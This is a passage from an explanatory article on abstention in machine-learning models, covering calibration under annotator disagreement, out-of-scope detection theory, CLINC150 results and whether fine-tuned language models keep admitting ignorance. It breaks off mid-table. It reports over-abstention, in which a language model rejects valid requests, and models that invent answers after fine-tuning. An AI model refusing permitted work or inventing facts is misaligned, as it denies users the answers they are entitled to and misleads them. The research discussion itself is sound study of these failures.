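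The study can't show whether masking makes a network overconfident. AUROC depends only on how a network ranks the X-rays, and a network that scored two X-rays 0.927 and 0.985 instead of 0.70 and 0.80 would still rank them in the same order. The validation set also had no uncertain answers, because three radiologists graded each observation as present, likely, unlikely or absent, and the team merged these grades into positive and negative before taking a majority vote. With no uncertain answers to match and the "uncertain" output discarded at test time, a network that had learned to recognise doubtful X-rays would have got no credit for it.

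### The case for filtering

Filtering can produce a more accurate model with less data. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, had five crowdworkers judge whether each of 10,753 tweets was offensive. They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on three sets of 900 tweets each and on combinations of those sets. The votes were unanimous in the first set, four to one in the second and three to two in the third. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are offensive with the share of offensive tweets that the model flags.

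Training on the 900 unanimous tweets gave an F1 of 0.746, and training on all 2,700 gave 0.745. Adding only the tweets with three-to-two votes to the unanimous set lowered the score to 0.723, while adding only those with four-to-one votes raised it to 0.755. A developer who wanted the best F1 would therefore drop the three-to-two tweets but keep the four-to-one tweets, which a strict unanimity rule would remove.

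The close votes still contained useful information. Training on them alone gave 0.639, and replacing their labels with random ones cut this to 0.505. The team had also used test questions to remove careless annotators, and after reading the disputed tweets they attributed most of the disagreement to real differences in interpretation. Some tweets needed context that the annotators didn't have, and others were rhetorical questions.

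Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, found a similar benefit in street photographs. They scored each instance for ambiguity using the answers to the question of whether it shows a human being:

$$\alpha = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n_?}{n}\right) \cdot 2\left|\frac{n_{\text{yes}}}{n - n_?} - \frac{1}{2}\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers and *n* with a question mark is the number of annotators who couldn't say. Six yes, two no and two "can't say" answers give an ambiguity of 0.6, and changing one yes to a no raises it to 0.8. The team removed every instance at 0.65 or above and retrained a pedestrian detector. Precision improved and recall fell slightly, and the overall result was better on three of the four test subsets.

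The exception was the subset of partly hidden people, where the detector trained on everything did better. Partly hidden people are hard to label, so the filter had removed a disproportionate number of them, and they may be the most important pedestrians for a car to detect. Two caveats are that a model estimated the annotators' answers instead of people giving them, and that two of the four authors work for an annotation company.

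Neither study measured calibration, but their results are consistent with the clinic calculation. A unanimity filter moves every probability away from 0.5 but never across it, so the most likely label stays the same. The filtered model can therefore classify as well as before, or better if the filter removed some mistakes. But its confidence becomes useless for deciding when to abstain.

Test sets built from labels that annotators agree on hide how poorly a model handles ambiguous inputs. The BERT model trained on unanimous tweets scored 0.847 on unanimous test tweets and 0.552 on those where annotators split three to two. Leonardelli and colleagues then re-annotated 1,173 tweets from the test set of OffensEval, a public competition to detect offensive language, and found that at least four of five annotators agreed on more than 90% of them. The competing systems averaged 0.915 on the unanimous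 tweets and 0.656 on the three-to-two splits. A developer who saw only the overall score would have little reason to suspect that the systems needed to abstain.

### What happens when the disputed rows stay in

Keeping the disputed rows helps somewhat, even if each has only its majority label. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on the majority labels of three collections of social media posts, including Leonardelli's tweets. The classifier's average probability for a post's majority label during training correlated with annotator agreement on that post, at 0.44, 0.37 and 0.45 in the three collections. The classifiers were not given the individual votes, so their lower confidence on disputed posts must have come from the posts and their majority labels. A likely reason is that similar disputed posts have different majority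 labels, and the model averages over them.

The correlation is moderate and doesn't amount to calibration. The measure is also imperfect, because a low probability for the majority label could mean either that the model is unsure or that it is confident in the other label.

A majority label still exaggerates agreement. If three annotators each say "urgent" with probability 0.7, the majority is "urgent" 78.4% of the time, which is closer to 70% than the 92.7% among the rows that pass the unanimity filter, but still well above it. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) analysed this effect in *How many labelers do you have?* for a two-label model in which the log-odds are a weighted sum of the input's features. They found that training on every individual vote recovers the correct weights, while training on majority votes recovers their direction but makes them too large, by a factor that grows roughly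 with the square root of the number of annotators.

The unanimity filter multiplies the log-odds by the number of annotators, so going from 4 annotators to 16 quadruples the exaggeration it causes, while the exaggeration from majority voting roughly doubles. Cheng and colleagues also found that clean labels from majority votes make classification accuracy more robust when the model's assumptions about how annotators choose their answers are wrong.

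Checking calibration against majority labels won't reveal the problem. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset with three clusters of points. The annotators agree on two clusters and split 70 to 30 on the third. The researchers trained a small network on the majority labels and then adjusted it with temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the model's scores by one number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

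Tao's team measured calibration error by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced the error from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but increased it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes. Developers normally use temperature scaling to reduce overconfidence, but here the fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident about the disputed cluster.

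The pattern also appeared in real data. The team used 3,113 sentence pairs from SNLI and its successor, each with 100 annotations from the ChaosNLI collection. For the language model RoBERTa-Large, the error against individual votes was 27.79% before correction and 10.55% after temperature scaling on majority labels. A far more flexible correction fitted to the same labels left an error of 11.55%. Fitting the single temperature to one randomly drawn vote per pair instead reduced the error to 2.82%. On a set of small photographs with about 51 annotations each, the same change cut the error from 4.29% to 1.45%. The network's answers were identical in each comparison because a temperature never changes which label ranks first.

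Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, changed the training labels instead. They collected about six new annotations per image for a set of digit images, then trained small networks on either the new majority label or the full distribution of votes. This comparison separates the benefit of using the full distribution from the benefit of correcting wrong labels, which earlier studies had mixed together. Training on the full distribution improved accuracy somewhat, but the larger benefit was better calibration on the difficult images.

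These experiments discarded votes but kept the rows, so they don't directly measure the effect of dropping disputed rows. But in both the three-annotator example and the theory, majority voting is milder than dropping those rows. A unanimity filter would therefore probably damage calibration on ambiguous inputs at least as much.

### Repairing the threshold

If the clinic's filtered model still ranks messages correctly, raising the threshold could fix its decisions. Filtering with three annotators turns a true probability of 0.80 into 0.985, so the clinic could have the model answer only above 0.985. This threshold depends on the calculation's assumptions and leaves little room for error, because filtering compresses all probabilities from 0.80 upwards into the top 1.5% of the scale. A single threshold may also not suit both labels. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification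 Reliability* proposes a separate threshold for each class when the probabilities are unreliable.

Temperature scaling is a neater fix. Since the filter multiplies the log-odds by the number of annotators, dividing the scores by 3 would exactly restore the original probabilities in the ideal case, bringing 0.927 back to 0.70. To avoid relying on the ideal case, the clinic could set aside some in-scope messages before training, including those that split the annotators, draw one vote at random for each, and fit the temperature to those votes. Tao and colleagues found that a single vote per item worked about as well as the full distribution.

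The clinic already has these votes, so this would require almost nothing beyond the messages it sets aside. But a single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident about wounds and underconfident about medicines. It also doesn't help with the 80 out-of-scope messages. A question about a bill has no correct share of votes for "urgent", and a model with two outputs will give one of them a probability of at least 0.5 at any temperature.

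## Can a classifier recognise out-of-scope inputs it never saw in training?

Out-of-scope messages are harder for the clinic's classifier than ambiguous ones. The message about red stitches resembles some of the 800 valid messages, but for "Why did you bill me twice?", the classifier would have to recognise that neither label applies, and the valid messages include no examples where neither does.

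A classifier can sometimes recognise out-of-scope inputs it never saw in training, because they happen to look different from its training data. Researchers usually call such inputs out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from a different source than the training data. However, an out-of-distribution input can still be in scope, such as a message to the clinic that describes chest pain in unusual slang.

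### Confidence only compares the labels with each other

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If a message scores 8 for "urgent" and 5 for "routine", the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.953. The probability is the same if the scores are −5 and −8. Two low scores might mean that neither label fits, but softmax discards that information. The cross-entropy loss depends on the same differences, so it does not directly train the model to give low scores to messages that fit neither label.

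Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that confidence-based detectors treat uncertainty about which label is right as uncertainty about whether any label is right. A classifier trained to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck because the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. The classifier could also have low confidence on a photo of both a car and a truck, even though the photo is in scope.

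The team tested this on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Some of its photos contain objects from several categories. Confidence scores barely separated these valid but ambiguous photos from photos of unseen categories, with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. On average across 14 networks and several sets of unfamiliar images, a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the valid photos also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

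Li and colleagues found the same with text. They set the threshold in the same way for a language model that was 96.3% accurate on the multi-genre successor to SNLI. The model accepted over 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI and over 92% from QNLI, a dataset that asks whether a sentence answers a question. The QNLI result is more worrying because the task is different. SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model could have answered many of its pairs correctly, and accepting them isn't clearly a failure.

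### High confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in ReLU networks, a common type, confidence rises for inputs that are nothing like the training data. A ReLU network is built from units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. These units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.

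The proof multiplies almost any input by a growing number *α*. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate. Suppose that the scores for "urgent" and "routine" start equal, and that "urgent" rises by 0.5 and "routine" by 0.2 each time *α* grows by 1. The gap is 3 at *α* = 10, which gives a confidence of 0.953, and 9 at *α* = 30, which gives 0.9999. As *α* increases further, confidence approaches 1. The result requires only that no two labels have exactly the same rates in the outer region, which is true of almost any trained network.

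Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this. Dividing the scores by 3 just means *α* has to be three times as large to reach the same confidence. A rejection threshold such as Chow's doesn't catch these inputs either, because their confidence is above any threshold.

The theorem relies on scaling an input indefinitely, which isn't possible for a photograph, because pixels have a maximum brightness, or for a patient's message, because text can't be multiplied by a number. The proof also doesn't cover the attention layers in models like BERT. The problem comes from the architecture, since Hein and colleagues show that another type of network, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, gives all labels nearly equal probabilities for inputs far from those examples.

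Their results on ordinary images were less extreme. A network trained on photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 0.949 on new photos of the same kinds, 0.800 on photos of house numbers and 0.825 on random noise. Although confidence fell, a threshold that accepted 95% of the new animal and vehicle photos also accepted 78% of the house numbers. When the team searched near the noise images for inputs with the highest confidence, average confidence rose to 1.000.

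### What valid rows can and can't guarantee

A better detector might not rely on confidence at all. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied mathematically whether any method could learn to detect out-of-scope inputs from valid rows alone. They call the problem learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error as the number of valid rows grows, at a rate that holds for every case under consideration.

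Suppose a fraction *α* of future inputs is out of scope (a different *α* from Hein's). The expected error of a classifier *h* is

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

The first part is its error on in-scope inputs and the second is its error on out-of-scope inputs. Valid rows contain no information about *α*. Fang and colleagues show that detection is therefore learnable only if some classifiers come close to the lowest possible error on both parts at once, so the developer never has to trade one against the other.

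This condition fails if the two kinds of input overlap. "Please call me back" could come from a patient with chest pain or a patient with a billing complaint, so no classifier can accept every valid message and reject every out-of-scope one. The best compromise depends on how often each kind of patient sends the message, and the clinic has records of only one kind. Detection is therefore not learnable if every possible pair of distributions is allowed.

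Fang and colleagues' second impossibility theorem shows that detection can be unlearnable even when no input can come from both sources. It applies when the classifiers have limited flexibility, any given input could be out of scope, and a classifier can accept infinitely many inputs. In ordinary supervised learning, limited flexibility normally guarantees that a model can learn from enough data. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues find that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

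It doesn't help the clinic that the number of messages under 500 characters is finite. The obvious detector for a finite set accepts only messages it has already seen, so it would need to see almost every possible valid message before it was useful.

The clinic has to learn a category that it filtered out, and Garov and Chaudhuri describe detection in general this way. One of their proofs illustrates the difficulty using numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs. All the out-of-scope inputs lie at a single unknown point, and valid inputs can lie anywhere else. A million valid examples rule out at most a million points and leave infinitely many candidates. A detector that accepts everything misses the out-of-scope inputs, while one that rejects every number it hasn't seen may reject nearly all the valid ones.

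This example disproved a conjecture from Fang's earlier work that limited flexibility is enough whenever a perfect detector exists. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that no method can guarantee an expected error below *α*(1 − *α*), where *α* is the share of inputs that are out of scope, if the only assumption is that there is no overlap. If 8% of inputs are out of scope, that limit is 7.4%, only slightly below the 8% error from accepting everything.

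They then worked out which further assumptions make detection possible.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable from valid rows? | Method |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | |
| Out-of-scope inputs are at least a known distance from all valid inputs | Yes | Accept anything within that distance of a training example |
| The out-of-scope inputs have a smooth density | Yes | Accept anything within a small radius of a training example |
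| The valid inputs have a smooth density | Yes | Accept regions where valid examples are dense enough |
| The valid inputs fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | |
| The valid inputs fill a convex region and have a density | Yes | Accept anything that lies between training examples |

Because no out-of-scope input can lie within the minimum distance of a valid one, the detector can safely accept everything within that distance of a training example. As the examples accumulate, these regions cover almost all the valid inputs. The detector's only mistakes are over-abstention, meaning that it rejects inputs the model could have answered.

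Smoothness has a similar effect and doesn't require a strict gap. If the density of out-of-scope inputs can't jump, it must be close to zero near any valid input, so a small ball around a training example contains very few out-of-scope inputs. Convexity alone is not enough, because most valid inputs could lie exactly on the edge of the valid region, where a finite sample doesn't show how far the region extends.

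"Yes" in this table is a weaker guarantee than Fang's definition of learnable. It means that the error eventually falls as the clinic collects more rows, but the clinic can't calculate in advance how many it will need. Under the distance and smoothness assumptions, it can calculate that number if it also knows a maximum size for the valid region.

A developer who has only valid rows therefore has to assume where the other inputs lie, and can't test that assumption with those rows. The clinic could accept any message within some distance of its 800 examples, but the examples don't show where billing questions begin. If the distance is too large, billing questions get through, and if it is too small, the nurse has to read almost everything.

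### Detectors that measure distance

Many practical detectors classify an input as out-of-distribution if it is far from the training examples. They usually measure this distance between features, the internal numbers that a network computes just before its scores.

Features that are good enough for the task may not separate new kinds of input from the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on photos of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs using a standard feature distance. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs. The clinic's model could easily have the same problem. Billing questions may end up among the "routine" messages because they don't mention symptoms.

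To find the best result any such detector could achieve, the team trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both valid and unfamiliar images. Even with those examples, it couldn't separate the two completely. Larger networks did better, but the largest, pretrained on internet images, still had an error of more than 5%. Keeping only the most useful features improved the distance measure by over 10 percentage points on average. But selecting them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best features for one kind could be worse for another.

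Training several networks and checking whether they disagree has a different weakness. With more valid data, the networks become more certain about how to separate the permitted labels, so they can also agree more on inputs that fit none of those labels. In a small experiment by Li and colleagues with a Bayesian approximation of this method, detection of out-of-scope inputs got worse as the training set grew.

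Distance can still be useful alongside confidence. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that feature distance was better than confidence at detecting unfamiliar artefacts in medical images, but worse at identifying the model's wrong predictions. The clinic needs to catch both billing questions and wrongly sorted symptoms, so it might need both measures. Relying on any single score also has a mathematical limit. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends an earlier proof that different sources of data can produce identical score distributions, and no threshold on that score can then tell them apart.

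Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier's confidence or features to recognise out-of-scope inputs is fundamentally flawed. That seems too strong as practical advice, since they accept that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that those benchmarks may satisfy favourable assumptions. If so, a developer can learn little from a good benchmark result about how the methods handle out-of-scope inputs that are closer to the valid ones.

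### CLINC150

Out-of-scope messages to a real assistant often resemble valid ones. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150 to test classifiers on such messages. The dataset has 22,500 requests to a virtual assistant covering 150 intents, such as transferring money or asking for a joke, with 100 training requests for each intent. It also has 1,200 out-of-scope requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing", with 100 for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. A variant has 250 out-of-scope requests for training.

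Crowdworkers wrote the out-of-scope requests in the same style as the others, and some were failed attempts to write a valid request. Collecting them was laborious. Only about 69% of the requests that workers wrote for out-of-scope prompts were out of scope.

Larson and colleagues tried adding a 151st label for out-of-scope requests and, separately, setting a threshold on the classifier's probability. Below, recall is the share of out-of-scope test requests that the system identified.

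| System | Out-of-scope training rows | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, extra label | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, threshold | None | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT, extra label | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Rasa, extra label | 250 | 90.9% | 66.0% |

Rasa, a platform for building chatbots, had the highest recall, but it made far more mistakes than BERT on valid requests. Applying a threshold to a model trained only on valid rows beat adding an extra label with 100 training rows, but the team chose the threshold that worked best on validation data that included out-of-scope requests. A developer without such requests couldn't have tuned it this way and might have got a worse result.

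Halving the number of valid training rows raised out-of-scope recall for most systems with an extra label. Rasa's recall rose from 45.3% to 55.0%, though BERT's hardly changed. This fits the gradient argument, since fewer valid rows were lowering the extra label's score.

An extra label also depends on having the right training examples. In Li's experiments, a network learned to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "neither". It then correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to the valid categories. If the clinic's only out-of-scope examples were billing questions, its model might still label a job application "routine".

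CLINC150 is still used, but some researchers drop its out-of-scope requests, which are what make it unusual. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), which groups texts by topic, keeps these requests as a "none" category and notes that two earlier papers on the same task dropped them.

### Language models as detectors

Fine-tuned classifiers have improved little on this test. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with 250 out-of-scope rows. It had 96.0% in-scope accuracy and 58.1% out-of-scope recall, almost the same as BERT in 2019. They also gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 a list of the intents and the option to answer "out of scope", without fine-tuning or examples. Its out-of-scope recall was higher than RoBERTa's, at 85.6%, but its in-scope accuracy was lower, at 89.2%.

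Some of this accuracy was lost to over-abstention. Judging from the published scores, Claude rejected about 160 of the 4,500 valid test requests, while RoBERTa rejected about 10. Out-of-scope requests make up 18% of this test. If they were much rarer, most of Claude's rejections could be mistakes.

A language model has an advantage because it takes the labels as text and can check whether a request matches any of them. An ordinary classifier is trained only to choose between its outputs. Rodrigues and Vas showed the difference by training RoBERTa on half of the intents and testing it on the other half. RoBERTa scored 0% because it had no outputs for the new intents, while Claude scored 93.9% when given a list of them.

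This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because Claude's ability came from the large amount of other text it had already trained on, not from the valid rows. That text might include CLINC150, which has been public since 2019. The study also tested only one language model, and it was written from the perspective of running a commercial voice assistant.

Long lists of intents make out-of-scope requests harder to detect. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that all the language models it tested became better at detecting these requests when they had fewer intents to choose from. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) use a small classifier to propose the three most likely intents. If the classifier seems uncertain, a language model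 either picks one of the three or rejects the request.

Zaera and colleagues also create abstention targets from valid rows alone. They show the language model each training request twice. The first time, the target is the correct intent. The second time, the listed options are three wrong intents and the target is "out of scope". A request to transfer money, for instance, is out of scope if the only options are to hear a joke, check the weather or set an alarm. The request is still valid, but the model is trained to reject a list in which nothing fits.

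They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B this way with only five requests per intent. On real messages to a company's assistant, with the language model judging every message, out-of-scope recall rose from 40.3% to 69.8% and in-scope accuracy rose from 76.8% to 85.6%. About half of the messages the model rejected were in scope, both before and after fine-tuning. On three public collections of chatbot messages, in-scope accuracy fell by between 0.2 percentage points, for a fitness shop, and 6.3, for a mattress shop.

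## Does a language model that can say "I don't know" still say it after fine-tuning?

Developers often fine-tune a model that already declines some questions. The clinic might fine-tune such a chat model on its doctors' working hours, using only rows with a definite answer. By the gradient argument, those rows don't train the model to abstain. But it could abstain before fine-tuning, and it might still do so when a patient asks about a doctor who doesn't exist.

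### Fine-tuning on invented contracts

In *Don't Make It Up*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still abstain after this kind of training. They first confirmed that both models admitted ignorance about things they had never encountered. Asked for the warranty period in a contract between two invented companies, Kbyymf SA and Fcgqkv Ltd, Llama replied that it had no information about the contract and that the names looked fictional.

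The team fine-tuned each model separately on three datasets. PISTOL has 20 invented contracts and TOFU has 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each. The third dataset covers news events from after both models' training data ended. Every question has a definite answer that the model couldn't have known beforehand.

To measure abstention, the team asked 187 questions about things that don't exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport called "ftszeqohwq", and had 20 people judge the replies. A reply counted as abstention only if it clearly expressed ignorance and referred to the content of the question, so a bare "I don't know" might not count.

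Conventional fine-tuning almost eliminated abstention. Fewer than 5% of replies passed after training on PISTOL or the news, and fewer than 20% after training on TOFU. This held for full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and for LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It also held for elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for an earlier behaviour, even though the team identified those weights using the kind of question the original model declined.

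The team got better results by replaying old behaviour, mixing the new rows with questions that the original model hadn't encountered as examples of abstention. This scored about 0.8 on PISTOL but below 0.5 on TOFU. The team's own method, SEAT, scored 0.954 for Llama on PISTOL.

| Training method (Llama, PISTOL) | Does anything in the loss favour abstaining? | Score on the 187 questions |
|---|---|---|
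| Full fine-tuning | No | Below 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning with SEAT's name-change term | Yes | 0.630 |
| Replay | Yes | About 0.8 |
| SEAT's sparse updates alone | No | 0.806 |
| SEAT | Yes | 0.954 |

### How SEAT preserves abstention

The first part of SEAT updates only some of the model's weights. Before training, it draws a random mask *m* with a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each weight that may not. Each training step is then

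$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, (m \odot \nabla \mathcal{L})$$

where *θ* is the list of weights, *η* is the learning rate and the circled dot multiplies the gradient by the mask, entry by entry. Freezing 80% of the weights worked best. Unlike the masked loss, this mask switches off weights and not rows, so every row still counts.

Shen and colleagues think that conventional fine-tuning damages abstention by shifting the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a question. They prove that the shift in one training step is at most a constant times the learning rate times the length of the masked gradient. Masking can't lengthen the gradient, so it can't raise this limit if the learning rate stays the same.

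But in the experiments, the learning rate for sparse training was twice the rate for full fine-tuning with Llama, and three times the rate with Qwen. A random fifth of a gradient's entries has about 0.45 of the full gradient's length, so if both models had 80% of their weights frozen, the limit for sparse training would be about 0.9 times the limit for full fine-tuning with Llama, and 1.3 times with Qwen. The proof therefore doesn't explain why SEAT worked on Qwen.

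The second part makes a copy of each training row and replaces the name in it with a random invented one. It then penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on the altered row:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}} + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\sum_y q(y \mid \tilde{x}) \log \frac{q(y \mid \tilde{x})}{p(y \mid \tilde{x})}\right]$$

Here *q* is the original model's probability, *p* is the current model's, and *x* with a tilde is the altered row. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree. The team set *γ*, the weight of this term, to 1.

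For each score, the gradient of the KL term is *p* − *q*, which is the same as the gradient of the ordinary loss except that the original model's probability replaces the target's 1 or 0. If the original model would have begun its reply with "I apologize", this term trains the new model to do the same. The altered rows therefore provide abstention targets that nobody has to write. The method depends on the original model abstaining properly, because the term would also preserve a habit of guessing.

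Sparse updates have no such target and still score 0.806, so a model can keep much of its abstention while training only on answered rows. Freezing most of the weights limits the damage, even though the loss doesn't protect abstention.

However, words like "imaginary" make many of the 187 questions easy to recognise as unanswerable. The team also used TOFU questions to test models trained on PISTOL, and PISTOL questions to test models trained on TOFU. These questions have no such clues. The other methods all did worse on this test than on the 187 questions, while SEAT scored between 0.91 and 0.96. In one of the paper's examples, a sparsely trained model invented a two-year warranty for the contract between Kbyymf SA and Fcgqkv Ltd.

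SEAT didn't achieve this by abstaining on everything. On well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, its average score was 0.991. These questions are very easy, though, so the test wouldn't reveal over-abstention on harder ones.

The human judges may also have been lenient. One reply they accepted as an abstention was about who chooses the shipping method in an unknown contract. It explained standard business practice and suggested that the seller would choose, even though the judges' instructions said to reject speculative answers.

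### Why R-Tuning did so badly in this test

R-Tuning, which is designed to teach models to admit ignorance, was one of the methods that failed. The way it works suggests that this failure is not evidence against training on abstention targets.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) first asks the model every training question and checks its answers. In the main version, called padding, the training target is the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. At test time, the model answers first, and a second prompt asks whether it is sure. A separate version replaces the answer in the target with an expression of uncertainty.

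Shen and colleagues describe the padding version in their appendix and report using the official code, but they don't say whether they used the second prompt. If the judges saw only the first reply, they would have seen an invented answer, even if the model would have answered "I am unsure" when asked. Nearly every PISTOL row would also have ended in "I am unsure", because the original models had no information about the contracts. The models would have had almost no examples of the difference between knowing and not knowing.

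Either explanation could account for the low score, though both are inferences. Every row in the padding version still trains the model to give an answer, so this version has no abstention targets in the strict sense. The result therefore doesn't show that abstention targets fail.

### What a model does instead of abstaining

After full fine-tuning on PISTOL, Llama gave the warranty period as "5." and a delivery address as "953 Aupudl Street". Both answers were made up, but they have the same form as the answers in PISTOL, where one company's address is "941 Tncnje Way".

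This fits the informed blind guess that Kang and colleagues described, in which a model learns only what kind of answer its unfamiliar rows have. Kang's team writes the guess as the single distribution that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar rows:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here *s* is the target or reward for row *i*. The input doesn't appear in the formula, so the guess is the same for every unfamiliar question. With cross-entropy loss, the best guess gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar targets. Every PISTOL row is unfamiliar and has a definite answer, so a model trained on PISTOL should give a similar kind of answer about a new contract.

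Kang's experiments started from Llama 2 7B, which had no instruction tuning. They can explain what kind of reply replaces abstention, but they don't show how a model loses an existing ability to abstain.

The TriviaQA experiment had a third condition as a control. The team counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model got more than 6 of its 12 sampled answers wrong.

| Training targets | Response as test questions became less familiar |
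|---|---|
| The correct answer on every row | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" on unfamiliar rows, the correct answer on the rest | More "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" targets, placed regardless of familiarity | No change in the mix of replies |

The second and third models trained on the same number of abstentions, but only the second learned when to abstain. A developer who assigns abstention targets at random should therefore expect the model to abstain too often on familiar questions and give wrong answers to unfamiliar ones.

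The team found the same pattern with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own replies and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. Abstaining earned −3 in one setting and 0 in the other. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 3, on average.

When abstaining is penalized as much as a wrong answer, guessing is better whenever *p*, the probability of being correct, is above zero. When abstaining gets a reward of zero, guessing is better only when *p* is above 0.6. As predicted, models trained with the first reward increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, while models trained with the second increasingly abstained.

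Before reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, the team trained the models in this experiment to say "I don't know" 40% of the time. This starting rate matters because a reward can strengthen only the replies a model produces. If fine-tuning has nearly eliminated abstention, a reward for abstaining may rarely have any effect.

In a long reply, a model can partly abstain by leaving out details it doesn't know. Kang's team trained models to write biographies and plot summaries, with a reward of +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. Checking every fact during training would have been too slow, so a second model estimated the rewards.

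This reward model also guessed when it scored claims about unfamiliar subjects. When its training examples came from GPT-3.5, whose output included facts that Llama 2 lacked, it gave high scores to false claims about such subjects. When the examples came from Llama 2, most claims about unfamiliar subjects were false, so it learned to give them low scores.

| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
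|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's replies | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's replies | 64% | 80% |

For the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning produced a story about a small yellow dog. The model trained with more cautious rewards described a series of short films featuring puppets.

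### Can the fine-tuned model still tell what it doesn't know?

A fine-tuned model that invents a warranty period may no longer distinguish known contracts from unknown ones, or it may still distinguish them but answer anyway. The second problem might take much less work to fix.

Shen and colleagues favour the first explanation. They reduced the model's activations for several kinds of question to a few dimensions and plotted them. Before fine-tuning, well-known facts were clearly separate from the invented contracts and authors. After full fine-tuning on PISTOL, both the facts and the contracts overlapped with the invented authors, whom the model still hadn't seen.

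Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, argue for the second. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and its honesty scores fell. They then trained a probe, a linear classifier, to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's activations, and it worked well at every layer. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one, so the two models represented the difference similarly.

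Both findings can be true. A plot shows only the few dimensions in which the activations vary most, and groups that overlap there can still be easy to separate using all the dimensions. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Shi's probes also used FalseQA, whose unanswerable questions have false premises, so they may have detected odd wording instead of gaps in the model's knowledge.

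Shi's other evidence is that honesty recovered sharply after only 60 training steps on R-Tuning-style data. This fits the idea that the model had kept the underlying ability, but a model might also learn a simple new habit in 60 steps.

The team's proposed repair is a better test. It finds the neurons that matter for honest replies but not for the new task, restores the ones that changed most to the values they had before fine-tuning, and adds a small correction. The table compares it with two other repairs, using questions about non-existent concepts and questions from KUQ, a collection of known and unknown questions. F1 counts a refusal as a prediction that the question is unanswerable. The gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, in percentage points.

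| Repair after training on HotpotQA | Non-existent concepts: F1 | Gap | KUQ: F1 | Gap | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 13.8 | 68.5 | 50.1 | 30.7% |
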